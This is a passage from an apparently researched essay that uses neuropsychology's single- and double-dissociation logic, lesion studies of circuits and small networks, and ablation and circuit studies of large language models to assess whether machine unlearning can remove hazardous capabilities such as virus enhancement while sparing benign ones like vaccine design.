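On this view, the second premise holds in a weaker form. A crossover between two patients is good evidence that the tasks differ somewhere in their machinery or in the demands they make on it. It provides very little evidence of how much machinery they share, which a safety engineer would need to know.

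### Removal needs only one direction

Unlearning only has to produce a single dissociation, in which the model loses a hazardous ability, such as enhancing viruses, and keeps a benign one, such as designing vaccines. The conditions for this are less demanding than those for a double dissociation, which also requires the reverse pattern that nobody wants, a model that can enhance viruses but cannot design vaccines.

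Suppose a hazardous task A and a benign task B each depend on a set of parts, and losing any one of those parts abolishes the task. A lesion can then remove A and spare B whenever A needs at least one part that B does not, whether or not B has parts of its own. If enhancing a virus takes everything that vaccine design takes and something more, an engineer can disable the extra part and leave vaccine design intact, but no lesion could remove vaccine design and spare virus enhancement. Similarly, a television can lose its colour and keep its picture, but it cannot lose its picture and still show colour.

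If vaccine design uses every part that virus enhancement uses, selective removal is impossible, because any lesion that abolishes enhancement also abolishes vaccine design. A model could still show a single dissociation between the two tasks, but only by losing vaccine design and keeping the dangerous capability.

The condition becomes stricter as the number of benign tasks grows, because the engineer has to spare all of them. A part that vaccine design does not need might still help public health laboratories recognise a dangerous mutation. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a dangerous capability emerges from combining apparently benign pieces of knowledge. If every piece has a legitimate use, there may be nothing the engineer can remove without harming a benign task.

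Partial damage can get around this condition. In Glymour's example, a shared module could become too weak for ovals but remain strong enough for rectangles. Similarly, weakening a part that both virology tasks use might stop virus enhancement and spare ordinary vaccine work. But it would probably also stop the most demanding vaccine work, which may be the work people most want a capable model to do.

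Disabling an ability is also different from erasing its parts. In the example with 95 shared parts, the hazardous task fails completely, but 95 of the 100 parts it needs must keep working because the benign task uses them. Anyone who could replace the missing five would restore the ability, and relearning experiments test how easily this happens. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that researchers who examine only a model's outputs can overestimate how much it has forgotten, because recoverable traces may remain in its internal representations. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", recommends trying to recover the supposedly lost capability and testing the model on new tasks that require it, without reusing prompts from the forget set.

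### Telling removal from general damage

Unlearning aims at a single dissociation, so a difference in difficulty between the tests could explain its results, which is the explanation Teuber and Shallice wanted to exclude. Suppose a model starts with 100 units of general capacity. A test of virus enhancement requires 85 units, and a set of easy questions about vaccine design requires 60. An unlearning method that reduces the model to 70 units will make it fail the hazardous test but still pass the benign one. The method has removed nothing specific to virus enhancement, but the results look like selective removal.

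Harder questions about vaccine design expose the mistake:

| Model | Virus enhancement (needs 85) | Easy vaccine questions (need 60) | Hard vaccine questions (need 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 units | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| General damage, 70 units | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Specific removal, 100 units | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The reverse case, in which the easy benign ability is lost and the hazardous one survives, would also rule out general damage, because a model with enough capacity for a task that needs 85 units has enough for one that needs 60. An experimenter could try to produce this case by using the same method to remove the benign ability, but the resulting model would be useful only as a control. A more convenient way to rule out general damage is to test benign tasks that are at least as hard as the hazardous ones.

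If performance survives on benign tasks that are harder than the impaired ones, a single dissociation is enough to rule out a shortage of general capacity. This is why the evidence from the three men with aphasia whom Varley and colleagues studied is persuasive. The men did better at bracketed arithmetic than at sentences that most healthy people would find easier.

General damage affects language models in this uneven way. Quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, is not designed to remove knowledge of a subject. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) measured its effect on three sets of mathematics problems. At one severe setting, a 32-billion-parameter model's score fell by 4.17% on problems from American mathematics competitions, by 1.40% on a set of mixed difficulty, and not at all on primary-school problems. The losses are small, but a researcher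 who used the competition problems as the forget set and the primary-school problems as the retain set would see a selective effect. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) reported a similar pattern after pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights. Pruning harmed difficult tasks most, even when the deleted weights were small.

Choosing benign questions that the original model answers as accurately as the hazardous ones is a sensible start, but it doesn't guarantee equal difficulty in Shallice's sense, because two tasks can begin with the same score and decline at different rates as damage increases. A related problem arose in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), where one ablation damaged a model's language ability so severely that its poorer predictions of brain activity might have reflected general corruption.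 The paper suggests varying the amount of damage and comparing lesions that harm overall performance equally but affect different parameters.

Unlearning researchers could adapt both controls. They could randomly damage copies of the original model by increasing amounts, and choose benign tasks whose scores fall at least as fast as the hazardous score. If an unlearning method then lowered the hazardous score much more than random damage did, for the same loss on the benign tasks, general damage would be a poor explanation for the drop in the hazardous score.

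Saldaña Ulloa (2026) found in *Reading Without a Reader* that a formula for selectivity can't replace these controls. The study disabled components of language models one at a time and tested whether any mattered more for comprehension (rating a correct form as more probable than a competitor) or for production (generating the correct form). A few lesions did far more harm than most. In the small model GPT-2, the largest loss in production was more than 100 times the median loss. Subtracting one kind of damage from the other therefore gave a result dominated by the larger number, even after rescaling.

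All three of the study's selectivity measures in fact measured total damage. They correlated with overall lesion size at between −0.88 and −0.97, and the largest lesions scored as selective in every model family. Replacing the scores with ranks removed this problem, but chance alone could then produce a rank difference of 0.96 across several hundred components. The maximum possible difference was 1, so no component could stand out from chance.

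Saldaña Ulloa also found that one half of the double dissociation was impossible by definition. A model that generates a one-token answer must have scored it above every other token, including the competitor, so it could never succeed at production and fail at comprehension. A missing reverse case may therefore reflect how the tests relate to each other rather than how the model works.

Tests of benign capabilities have to be close to the hazardous subject as well as hard. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) introduced a test that varies closeness systematically. When the task was to forget the Challenger disaster, the closest questions about knowledge the model should keep were about the space shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, and others moved gradually towards unrelated topics. An earlier evaluation had seemed to show good retention, but it used the same questions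 that the models saw in training. The new test showed that the models had also lost knowledge they were supposed to keep.

The distribution of losses across subjects can help distinguish general from local damage. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) removed hazardous biology from several models and then gave them MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of its questions, so they would account for about 15% of an evenly spread loss. They accounted for 57–75% of the actual loss, while scores on the remaining subjects fell by only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. A general loss of capacity is unlikely to explain this unless the biology questions were also unusually demanding. Although the loss was mostly in biology, much of the lost knowledge was benign.

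## Lesions in artificial systems whose structure is known

Experimenters already know how electronic circuits and small artificial networks work, so they can check what a double dissociation seems to reveal about the design of these systems. They can't do the same for a patient's brain, because no one can determine its design by looking inside.

### A memory circuit and a games console

Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, tried the inference on a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit of computer memory. Theirs consisted of two AND gates, two OR gates and three NOT gates, and it performed two tasks. In repetition, it received a stream of the letters *a* and *b* and output each one as it arrived. In rehearsal, it kept outputting one letter regardless of later input. A control signal switched it between the tasks.

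They worked out the effect of cutting each wire or damaging each gate in turn, for example by fixing a gate's output at 0 or 1. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both. A neuropsychologist with these results might propose a repetition module, a rehearsal module and a switch that chooses between them.

The circuit has no such modules. Its AND gates control whether a new letter gets in, its OR gates form a loop that holds the current letter, and each task uses both parts. Some lesions affect only one task because the tasks use these parts differently. After one kind of damage, the circuit can change from *a* to *b* but not back again, which ruins repetition but doesn't affect storing a single letter. After another kind, letters still pass through normally but the circuit can't store one.

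The dissociations therefore don't show that the circuit has separate modules, but 14 of the 30 lesions still removed one ability and spared the other, as unlearning is meant to do. An engineer could use such a lesion to get a flip-flop without rehearsal, even though no part of the circuit is a rehearsal module.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari games console. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip has transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*.

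Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and one game happens to need an operation that the others don't. They doubt the results would apply to other games. They also think lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation, because a game combines many operations.

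Unlearning can seem harmless if the benign tests don't cover the capabilities it damages. Someone who wanted a console that couldn't play *Donkey Kong* could remove one of these transistors, find the other two games intact and report no collateral damage, even though the change might have broken dozens of games that nobody had tried.

### Plaut's reading network

Flip-flops and processors have human designers, while brains and language models acquire much of their organisation by learning. The best-known lesion experiment on a trained network is by the psychologist David Plaut. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that he and Shallice had built to simulate a reading disorder. It pronounced written words by first working out their meaning. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes its layers:

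1. Thirty-two input units represent letters in particular positions.
2. Ten hidden units connect the letters to 98 semantic units, each of which stands for a feature of meaning.
3. Ten clean-up units exchange signals with the semantic units until the network settles on the meaning of a word it has learned.
4. Ten more hidden units connect the meaning to 61 units for speech sounds, which have another ten clean-up units.

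The network learned 40 words. *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) assumed, following earlier theories of meaning, that concrete words have more semantic features than abstract ones. When Plaut removed connections between the letters and the first hidden units, the network mainly lost the ability to read abstract words. When he removed connections to the semantic clean-up units, it mainly lost the ability to read concrete words. The two lesions reproduced the opposite reading problems of P.W. and C.A.V.

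Every word passes through both the direct connections from the letters and the clean-up units, so neither is a module for concrete or abstract words. Damage affects the two kinds of word differently because they depend on these parts to different degrees. A concrete word has a rich pattern of features and relies heavily on the clean-up units, which can correct a slightly wrong meaning. An abstract word has fewer features and relies less on the clean-up units and more on the direct connections. The network developed this partial modularity through training.

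These were the typical effects of damage at each site, but individual lesions varied. *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network* (Malharin and Magnuson, 2023) reports that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit. This is possible because two lesions that each remove a fifth of the connections at a site can remove different connections, and each connection matters more for some words than for others. Lesions between the letters and the hidden units harm abstract words most on average, but a particular lesion may remove connections that several concrete words need.

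Plaut therefore warned against drawing conclusions from single patients. The warning applies well to this pair, because C.A.V. was the only patient Plaut and Shallice knew of who read abstract words better than concrete ones. A rare patient could have an unusual lesion in the same system that is damaged in more typical ways in other patients.

Malharin and Magnuson found a similar result in a simpler network, which linked the sounds of 80 words directly to a layer of meanings. The units in that layer were also connected to one another. They trained ten versions of the network and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. Damage to the connections between sound and meaning produced both kinds of deficit at every level of severity, while damage to the connections within the layer of meanings harmed only concrete words. An experimenter who lesioned only the connections between sound and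 meaning would find no consistent specialisation, even though the connections within the layer of meanings were specialised.

### Network size and chance

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, suspected that such results depend on the size of the network. One of theirs had eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. It learned to copy a string of eight binary digits, except that it had to flip the last three digits whenever the first four were all the same. This gave 224 patterns that followed the main rule and 32 that followed the exception. Removing a single hidden unit or connection could produce a dissociation in either direction:

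| Part removed | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, but a few of them still strongly influenced the output. Bullinaria and Chater thought these units had no identifiable function of their own, so the double dissociation did not reveal one module for the rule and another for the exception.

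In larger networks, these double dissociations disappeared. Bullinaria explains why by measuring how much each hidden unit contributes to an output. If hidden unit *j* has activity *h*ⱼ and is connected to output *i* with weight *w*ᵢⱼ, its share of the total input to that output is

*C* = *w*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ / Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ*h*ₖ

Some weights are negative, so a single contribution can be larger than the total. Many contributions were this large in the network with 30 hidden units, and removing one could change the answer completely. Very few were in the network with 100 hidden units, so damage reduced performance gradually, and whatever the network had learned best survived longest. Only single dissociations remained, with regular patterns outlasting irregular ones. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before lesioning it gives reliable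 results.

Frequent items also survived longer than rare ones. In Virginia Marchman's earlier model of English past tenses, irregular verbs withstood damage better than regular ones, the reverse of Bullinaria and Chater's result. Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, and Bullinaria reproduced the reversal by changing the frequencies. Text about enhancing viruses is presumably much rarer in training data than text about vaccines. If language models behave like these networks, an unlearning method that causes general damage could remove the hazardous knowledge first and appear selective.

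Large networks could still have modules even though double dissociations disappear in them. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. If a lesion destroyed 50 of the 400 units at random, it would miss all the division units only about once in five million attempts, so random damage would almost never reveal the modules.

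Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, emphasize chance more. They trained a network with 130 input units, 200 hidden units and 160 output units to form English plurals and past tenses. They then made 1,065 separate lesions to one trained network, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. Although the lesions were the same size, their effects varied widely. Scores on regular verbs formed a skewed bell curve, with most lesions causing moderate impairment and a few causing very mild or very severe impairment.

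Scores on different kinds of word were correlated, but not perfectly. Some lesions therefore spared irregular nouns and badly damaged regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett regard these apparent double dissociations as the tails of the bell curve. They suggest that even arbitrary groups of words would sometimes dissociate this way.

Two features of the experiment probably made extreme results more common. The undamaged network got only 20 of its 26 irregular nouns right, so gaining or losing one word changed the score by five percentage points. Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training when the network performed worst, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. It may have had little of the spare capacity that made Bullinaria's larger networks degrade smoothly. The comparison between regular and irregular verbs, which is central to the debate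 about grammar, gave the weakest result. Few lesions severely harmed regular verbs while leaving irregular ones largely intact.

An engineer who tried 1,065 random ablations on a language model and kept the one that best separated two tests would face the same problem. The ablation would have that effect on those questions, but it might have a different effect on new questions about the same subjects. Testing it on new questions would show whether it had removed an ability or only some of the answers.

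Bullinaria replies that the two sets of results agree. Each of Plaut's two sites matters more for a different kind of word, so damage to each has a predictable effect. In Bullinaria's view, he and Plaut disagree only about whether to call the sites modules, a word Bullinaria would prefer to stop using. This account explains the typical effects of damage, but not why some individual lesions at the same site produced opposite deficits. Those deficits could be another effect of small network size, since Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each.

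Bullinaria also found an exception to the original claim about large networks. In a network with 100 hidden units, irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, which roughly offset their irregularity. Light damage then mostly affected regular items, and heavy damage mostly affected irregular ones. Bullinaria obtained a full crossover, which passes Shallice's stricter test, by comparing a network that had lost hidden units with one that had lost connections. Both sides thus accept that a double dissociation can occur without modules dedicated to the two tasks. Bullinaria thinks a double dissociation in a large, well-distributed network requires an unusual balance of factors, but that language may provide it, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

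### Looking for subspaces instead of neurons

All these experiments damaged individual units or connections, which can fail to separate functions that occupy different subspaces of the same units' activity. Suppose one function depends on the sum of two neurons' activities and another on the difference between them. Removing either neuron damages both functions, but an experimenter who rotates the axes by 45 degrees can remove the sum and keep the difference.

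Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for separations of this kind at three levels. They represent the network's activity as a vector **h** and multiply it by a matrix *Q*:

**z** = *Q***h** = [**z**_A, **z**_B, **z**_rest]

The first block of **z** should hold what function A needs, the second what function B needs, and the third everything else. The levels differ in the constraints on *Q*.

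At the neuron level, *Q* can only reorder the neurons, so the search succeeds only if the functions use different neurons. At the level of rotated subspaces, *Q* can also rotate the axes, so the search finds functions that lie along perpendicular directions. At the level of linear subspaces, *Q* can also stretch and skew the space, as long as the transformation is reversible, so the directions no longer have to be perpendicular. The levels are nested because every reordering is a distance-preserving transformation, and every such transformation is a reversible linear one.

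Saha and colleagues tested the method most thoroughly on recurrent networks, which process a task over many time steps and feed their activity back into themselves. They trained *Q* together with two simple linear readouts. One readout had to produce the answers to task A from **z**_A alone, and the other had to produce the answers to task B from **z**_B alone. At the neuron level, *Q* is an ordering of neurons, which can't be adjusted in the small steps that training requires, so they let each neuron belong partly to several positions during training and rounded the result to a true ordering at the end. For rotations, they used a formula that produces only valid rotations. For linear maps, they penalised a high condition number, which is the ratio of the map's largest stretch in any direction to its smallest.

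They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they converted its activity to **z**, set one block to zero, and converted the result back before the network continued. This lesions a subspace, and it can change every neuron's activity without destroying any neurons.

### The double dissociation index

To score the result, Saha and colleagues compare the damage that they wanted with the damage that they did not. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the falls in accuracy on each task when they ablate its own subspace, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the falls when they ablate the other task's subspace. The double dissociation index is

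DDI = max(0, min(*s*₁, *s*₂) − max(*c*₁, *c*₂))

The index is the weaker of the two intended effects minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if that difference is negative. A perfect double dissociation would bring it close to 1.

One set of ten networks received noisy signals about motion and colour, along with a cue that told them which to report. The linear search gave these average accuracies:

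| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended falls are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is fairly high, because each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50% and the index could not have been much higher than 0.37. Removing the rest of the activity harmed both tasks about equally (last row), which suggests that the two tasks also share something. Searches among neurons and rotated subspaces in these networks gave an index near zero.

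Since the linear search has the most freedom, it might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues checked this with random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions, and the index averaged 0.0009. When they shuffled the correct answers before training *Q*, the index averaged 0.010. The real maps averaged 0.261 in the same comparison, so the search's freedom alone does not explain the result.

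In the same networks, a direction could predict a signal well without being necessary for the task. An older method looks for the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion or colour signal. The directions it found accounted for about 77% of the variation in each, but removing one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. To disable the ability, Saha and colleagues had to remove a subspace of about 15 of the 256 dimensions.

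### When the search among neurons fails

A second set of recurrent networks learned 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues concentrated on two that seemed to have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They trained one network with the softplus function, which keeps neural activity from going negative, and another with tanh, which lets it range from −1 to 1.

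Earlier researchers had judged tanh networks non-modular by comparing how much each neuron's activity varied during the two tasks:

(Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

A value near 1 or −1 means that the neuron is active mainly in one task. By this measure, 74% of the neurons in the softplus network were specialised, but only 30% of those in the tanh network. The ablations gave the following values of the index:

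| Level of the search | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for the best set of neurons raised the tanh network's score only from 0.00 to 0.08, although a rotation was enough to separate the two tasks. A failed search among neurons therefore does not show that two functions can't be separated. An unlearning method that deletes neurons might cause heavy collateral damage in a network where a method that removes a subspace would cause much less.

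Subspaces did not separate every pair of tasks. In a second pair, the network compared two stimuli either immediately or after a delay, so the delayed task required everything the immediate one did, plus memory. In a third pair, both tasks required the same comparison, but one also required ignoring irrelevant stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the linear search scored no higher than 0.052 on either pair in the softplus network and 0.002 in the tanh network. Vaccine design and virus enhancement are probably more like these overlapping pairs than like the two unrelated tasks.

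These low scores are less discouraging for unlearning than they look, because a high index requires a dissociation in both directions, whereas unlearning requires only one. Removing the memory component might abolish the delayed comparison and leave the immediate one intact, but without a dissociation in the other direction the index would still be close to zero. Researchers would have to report the four falls in accuracy separately to show whether one-way removal works.

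Saha and colleagues also applied their method to three language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, looking for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning. Here they trained *Q* on groups of sentences to place paraphrases close together in the meaning subspace, and sentences with the same structure but different words close together in the grammar subspace. They then took new sentences and checked which others were nearest in each subspace.

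In the largest model, GPT-2 XL, reordering neurons did not separate meaning from grammar. With a linear map, the meaning subspace was about 5% as successful as the grammar subspace at finding the closest grammatical match, and the grammar subspace was about 21% as successful as the meaning subspace at finding the closest paraphrase. The models represent meaning and grammar along largely different directions.

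This experiment tested retrieval. Saha and colleagues describe it in their abstract as a dissociation under ablation, but they did not remove either subspace from a working language model and see what it could no longer do. In their motion and colour networks, removing a direction that predicted the signal well had almost no effect on performance. A language model might likewise keep its grammar after losing the subspace that best identifies grammatical structure, and only an ablation would show whether it does.

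## Ablation experiments on large language models

Saha and colleagues found separate directions for grammar and meaning in language models but did not disable either. Han and colleagues disabled selected neurons in working models and measured which abilities declined. Their experiment directly tests the argument's third premise, that language models are organised similarly to the brain.

They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or 2025, and 46 tasks in four domains. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain:

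- Language (8 tasks), such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural noun.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short computer programs.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as predicting whether a rubber duck will float.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner, so their assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

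### Attribution patching

Each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, too many to ablate one at a time for every task. Attribution patching estimates the importance of all of them at once. It uses minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The score for neuron *i* is

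attributionᵢ = (*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ′) × ∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the neuron's activity on the original prompt and *z*ᵢ′ is its activity on the alternative. *L* measures how much more likely the model is to give the original's answer ("are") than the alternative's ("is"). The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which *L* changes as the neuron's activity changes.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is the difference in activity, 1.5, times 0.2, or 0.3. A neuron that distinguishes the two nouns but doesn't affect the verb scores zero. Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 per model.

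The formula also gives a score of zero to any neuron that responds identically to both prompts, even if the model could not do the task without it. A neuron that helps to process every English sentence might be equally active for "keys" and "key". Attribution patching would miss it in every task, so the method can underestimate how many neurons two tasks share. Two tasks that share 95 neurons could look almost entirely separate if the method detected only the five unique to each.

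### Ablating the top neurons

Han and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of top neurons that two tasks share by the number that appear in either task's set. The average was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, so a task shares roughly 23% of its top neurons with another task in its domain and 6% with a task outside it. Even tasks from different domains share far more top neurons than expected by chance, since two random sets of this size would share about 0.1%.

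A clustering algorithm that wasn't given the four domains nearly recovered them from these overlaps, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their sentences scored only 0.39. In GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that fails most of the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the three kinds of reasoning, but these were not separate from one another.

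To check that the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and ablated them while the model did another. They replaced each neuron's activity with the activity it would have had on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The four domains differed considerably:

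| Domain | Loss from ablating neurons for another task in the domain | Loss in other domains from ablating this domain's neurons | Loss in this domain from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation. In one demonstration, Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they ablated its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they ablated its physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew false conclusions.

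The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker. Ablating other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on the social tasks almost half as much as ablating neurons from the social domain did, and the difference was not statistically significant in either direction. The overall average of 25.9 also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons and has the largest losses. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1.

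These ablations impaired abilities without abolishing them. The models began with average accuracies of 81% to 85% in the four domains, so even a loss of 32 points would leave them solving about half of the formal problems. A safety engineer would not accept a similarly partial loss in a model's ability to enhance viruses.

The type of ablation also exaggerates how much the models depend on these neurons, because activity from the alternative prompt pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on one 32-billion-parameter model, either setting the neurons to zero or replacing their activity with its average. The loss in formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zeroing and 8.0 with averaging. The loss in social reasoning fell from 5.6 to less than 2. The damage remained selective, but the model performed quite well without the neurons' normal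 activity when nothing misleading replaced it.

Ablating more neurons does more damage, but the damage becomes less selective. In the same model, with misleading activity and each domain counted equally, the average losses were:

| Share of neurons ablated | Loss in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

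Ablating 100 times as many neurons almost tripled the loss of performance on the target task and multiplied the loss on other tasks by 14, as partial modularity predicts. The most important neurons for a task are fairly specialised, while those ranked lower serve many tasks. To eliminate an ability completely, an engineer would probably have to disable many of these shared neurons too.

### Language units and circuits

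In an earlier search, AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the human language network by looking for regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the neurons in language models whose responses to the two differed most, then set their activations to zero, which impaired performance on language tasks. According to Han and colleagues, the approach gave mixed results when AlKhamissi's team extended it to reasoning.

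In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) question even the result for language. Some neurons are up to 20 times more active than others in their layer. The activity of these neurons is likely to differ greatly between any two kinds of text, and merely storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have found neurons that the whole model relies on rather than a language network.

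Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can perform a task when everything outside it receives activity from an altered prompt. They tested it with a measure called faithfulness:

*F* = (*m*_C − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀)

Here *m* is the whole model's score on the task, *m*_C is the circuit's score, and *m*₀ is the score when all the activity comes from the altered prompt. A circuit with *F* = 1 does everything the model does on that task. Hanna and colleagues ranked the connections between a model's components by importance and added them until *F* reached 0.85.

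They did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box. If the models had a language network like the brain's, the circuits for the first five tasks should have overlapped heavily with each other and very little with those for the other five.

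The circuits for form overlapped only slightly more with each other (median 0.15) than with the circuits in the other group (median 0.11). Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, and connections between those layers made up most of what the circuits had in common. Removing a whole feed-forward layer would therefore affect all ten tasks.

Running one task's circuit on another task gave more evidence of separation between form and use. A circuit for one form task recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on another form task, while circuits recovered only 1% to 5% when the two tasks were of different types. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by these results, all the form tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from individual neurons or whole components. But a circuit that recovers 11% of performance on a related task is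 far from a shared language module.

These findings seem less favourable to modularity than Han and colleagues' results, but the two teams measured different things. Han's team compared only the most important 0.1% of neurons. Hanna's team kept adding parts to a circuit until it could do most of the task. When the parts were whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, this took about a quarter of a model. The threshold experiments above suggest that specialisation decreases as more of a model is selected, so both results could be true of the same model.

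The two abilities in Pochinkov and Schoots's pruning study differed more than those in some of these comparisons. They found neurons specialised enough that their method could remove those that matter more for computer code than for other text. Code has its own vocabulary, punctuation and layout, so it should be relatively easy to separate from writing about history. Arithmetic may be harder to separate from code, because Han and colleagues found that code and mathematics tasks share many of their top neurons. A pruned model that can no longer code but can still write about history may therefore have lost some arithmetic too.

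### Artificial aphasia

In 2026 several teams lesioned language models to see whether their language would break down as it does in people with aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for lesions that produce a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, who had retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also taught it to recognise typical machine failures, such as endless repetition. They then searched among attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer:

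1. They ablated each head alone and ranked the heads by how strongly the classifier assigned the model's answer to the target type.
2. They ablated heads together in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%.
3. They restored every head that they could without letting the probability fall back to 50%.

The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, compared with 25 for the best of eight other methods. Ablating 101 attention heads reduced one model's fluent Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", although the model still answered that it knew the story. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

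However, the lesions for different types of aphasia had many heads in common. For the same model and task, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across all the pairs, the lesions shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. If removing a head made an answer look more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer look more like Wernicke's too.

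The specific symptoms also rarely carried over to new prompts, where the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. Yet the lesions damaged language generally. The lesioned models got a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. The search had found ways to make a particular answer resemble a type of aphasia, not heads responsible for grammar or meaning. An unlearning method that chose its lesion by the effect on answers to a few hazardous questions could fail in the same way.

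Directions in the activations produced the intended type of aphasia more consistently than lesions to sets of heads. The researchers subtracted a model's average activity on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average on patients' transcripts, then added the difference to an intact model's activity as it generated text. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for head lesions in the same models. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that subspaces can separate functions that individual units do not. But the directions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were very similar, and removing a direction that adds a symptom would not necessarily take away an ability.

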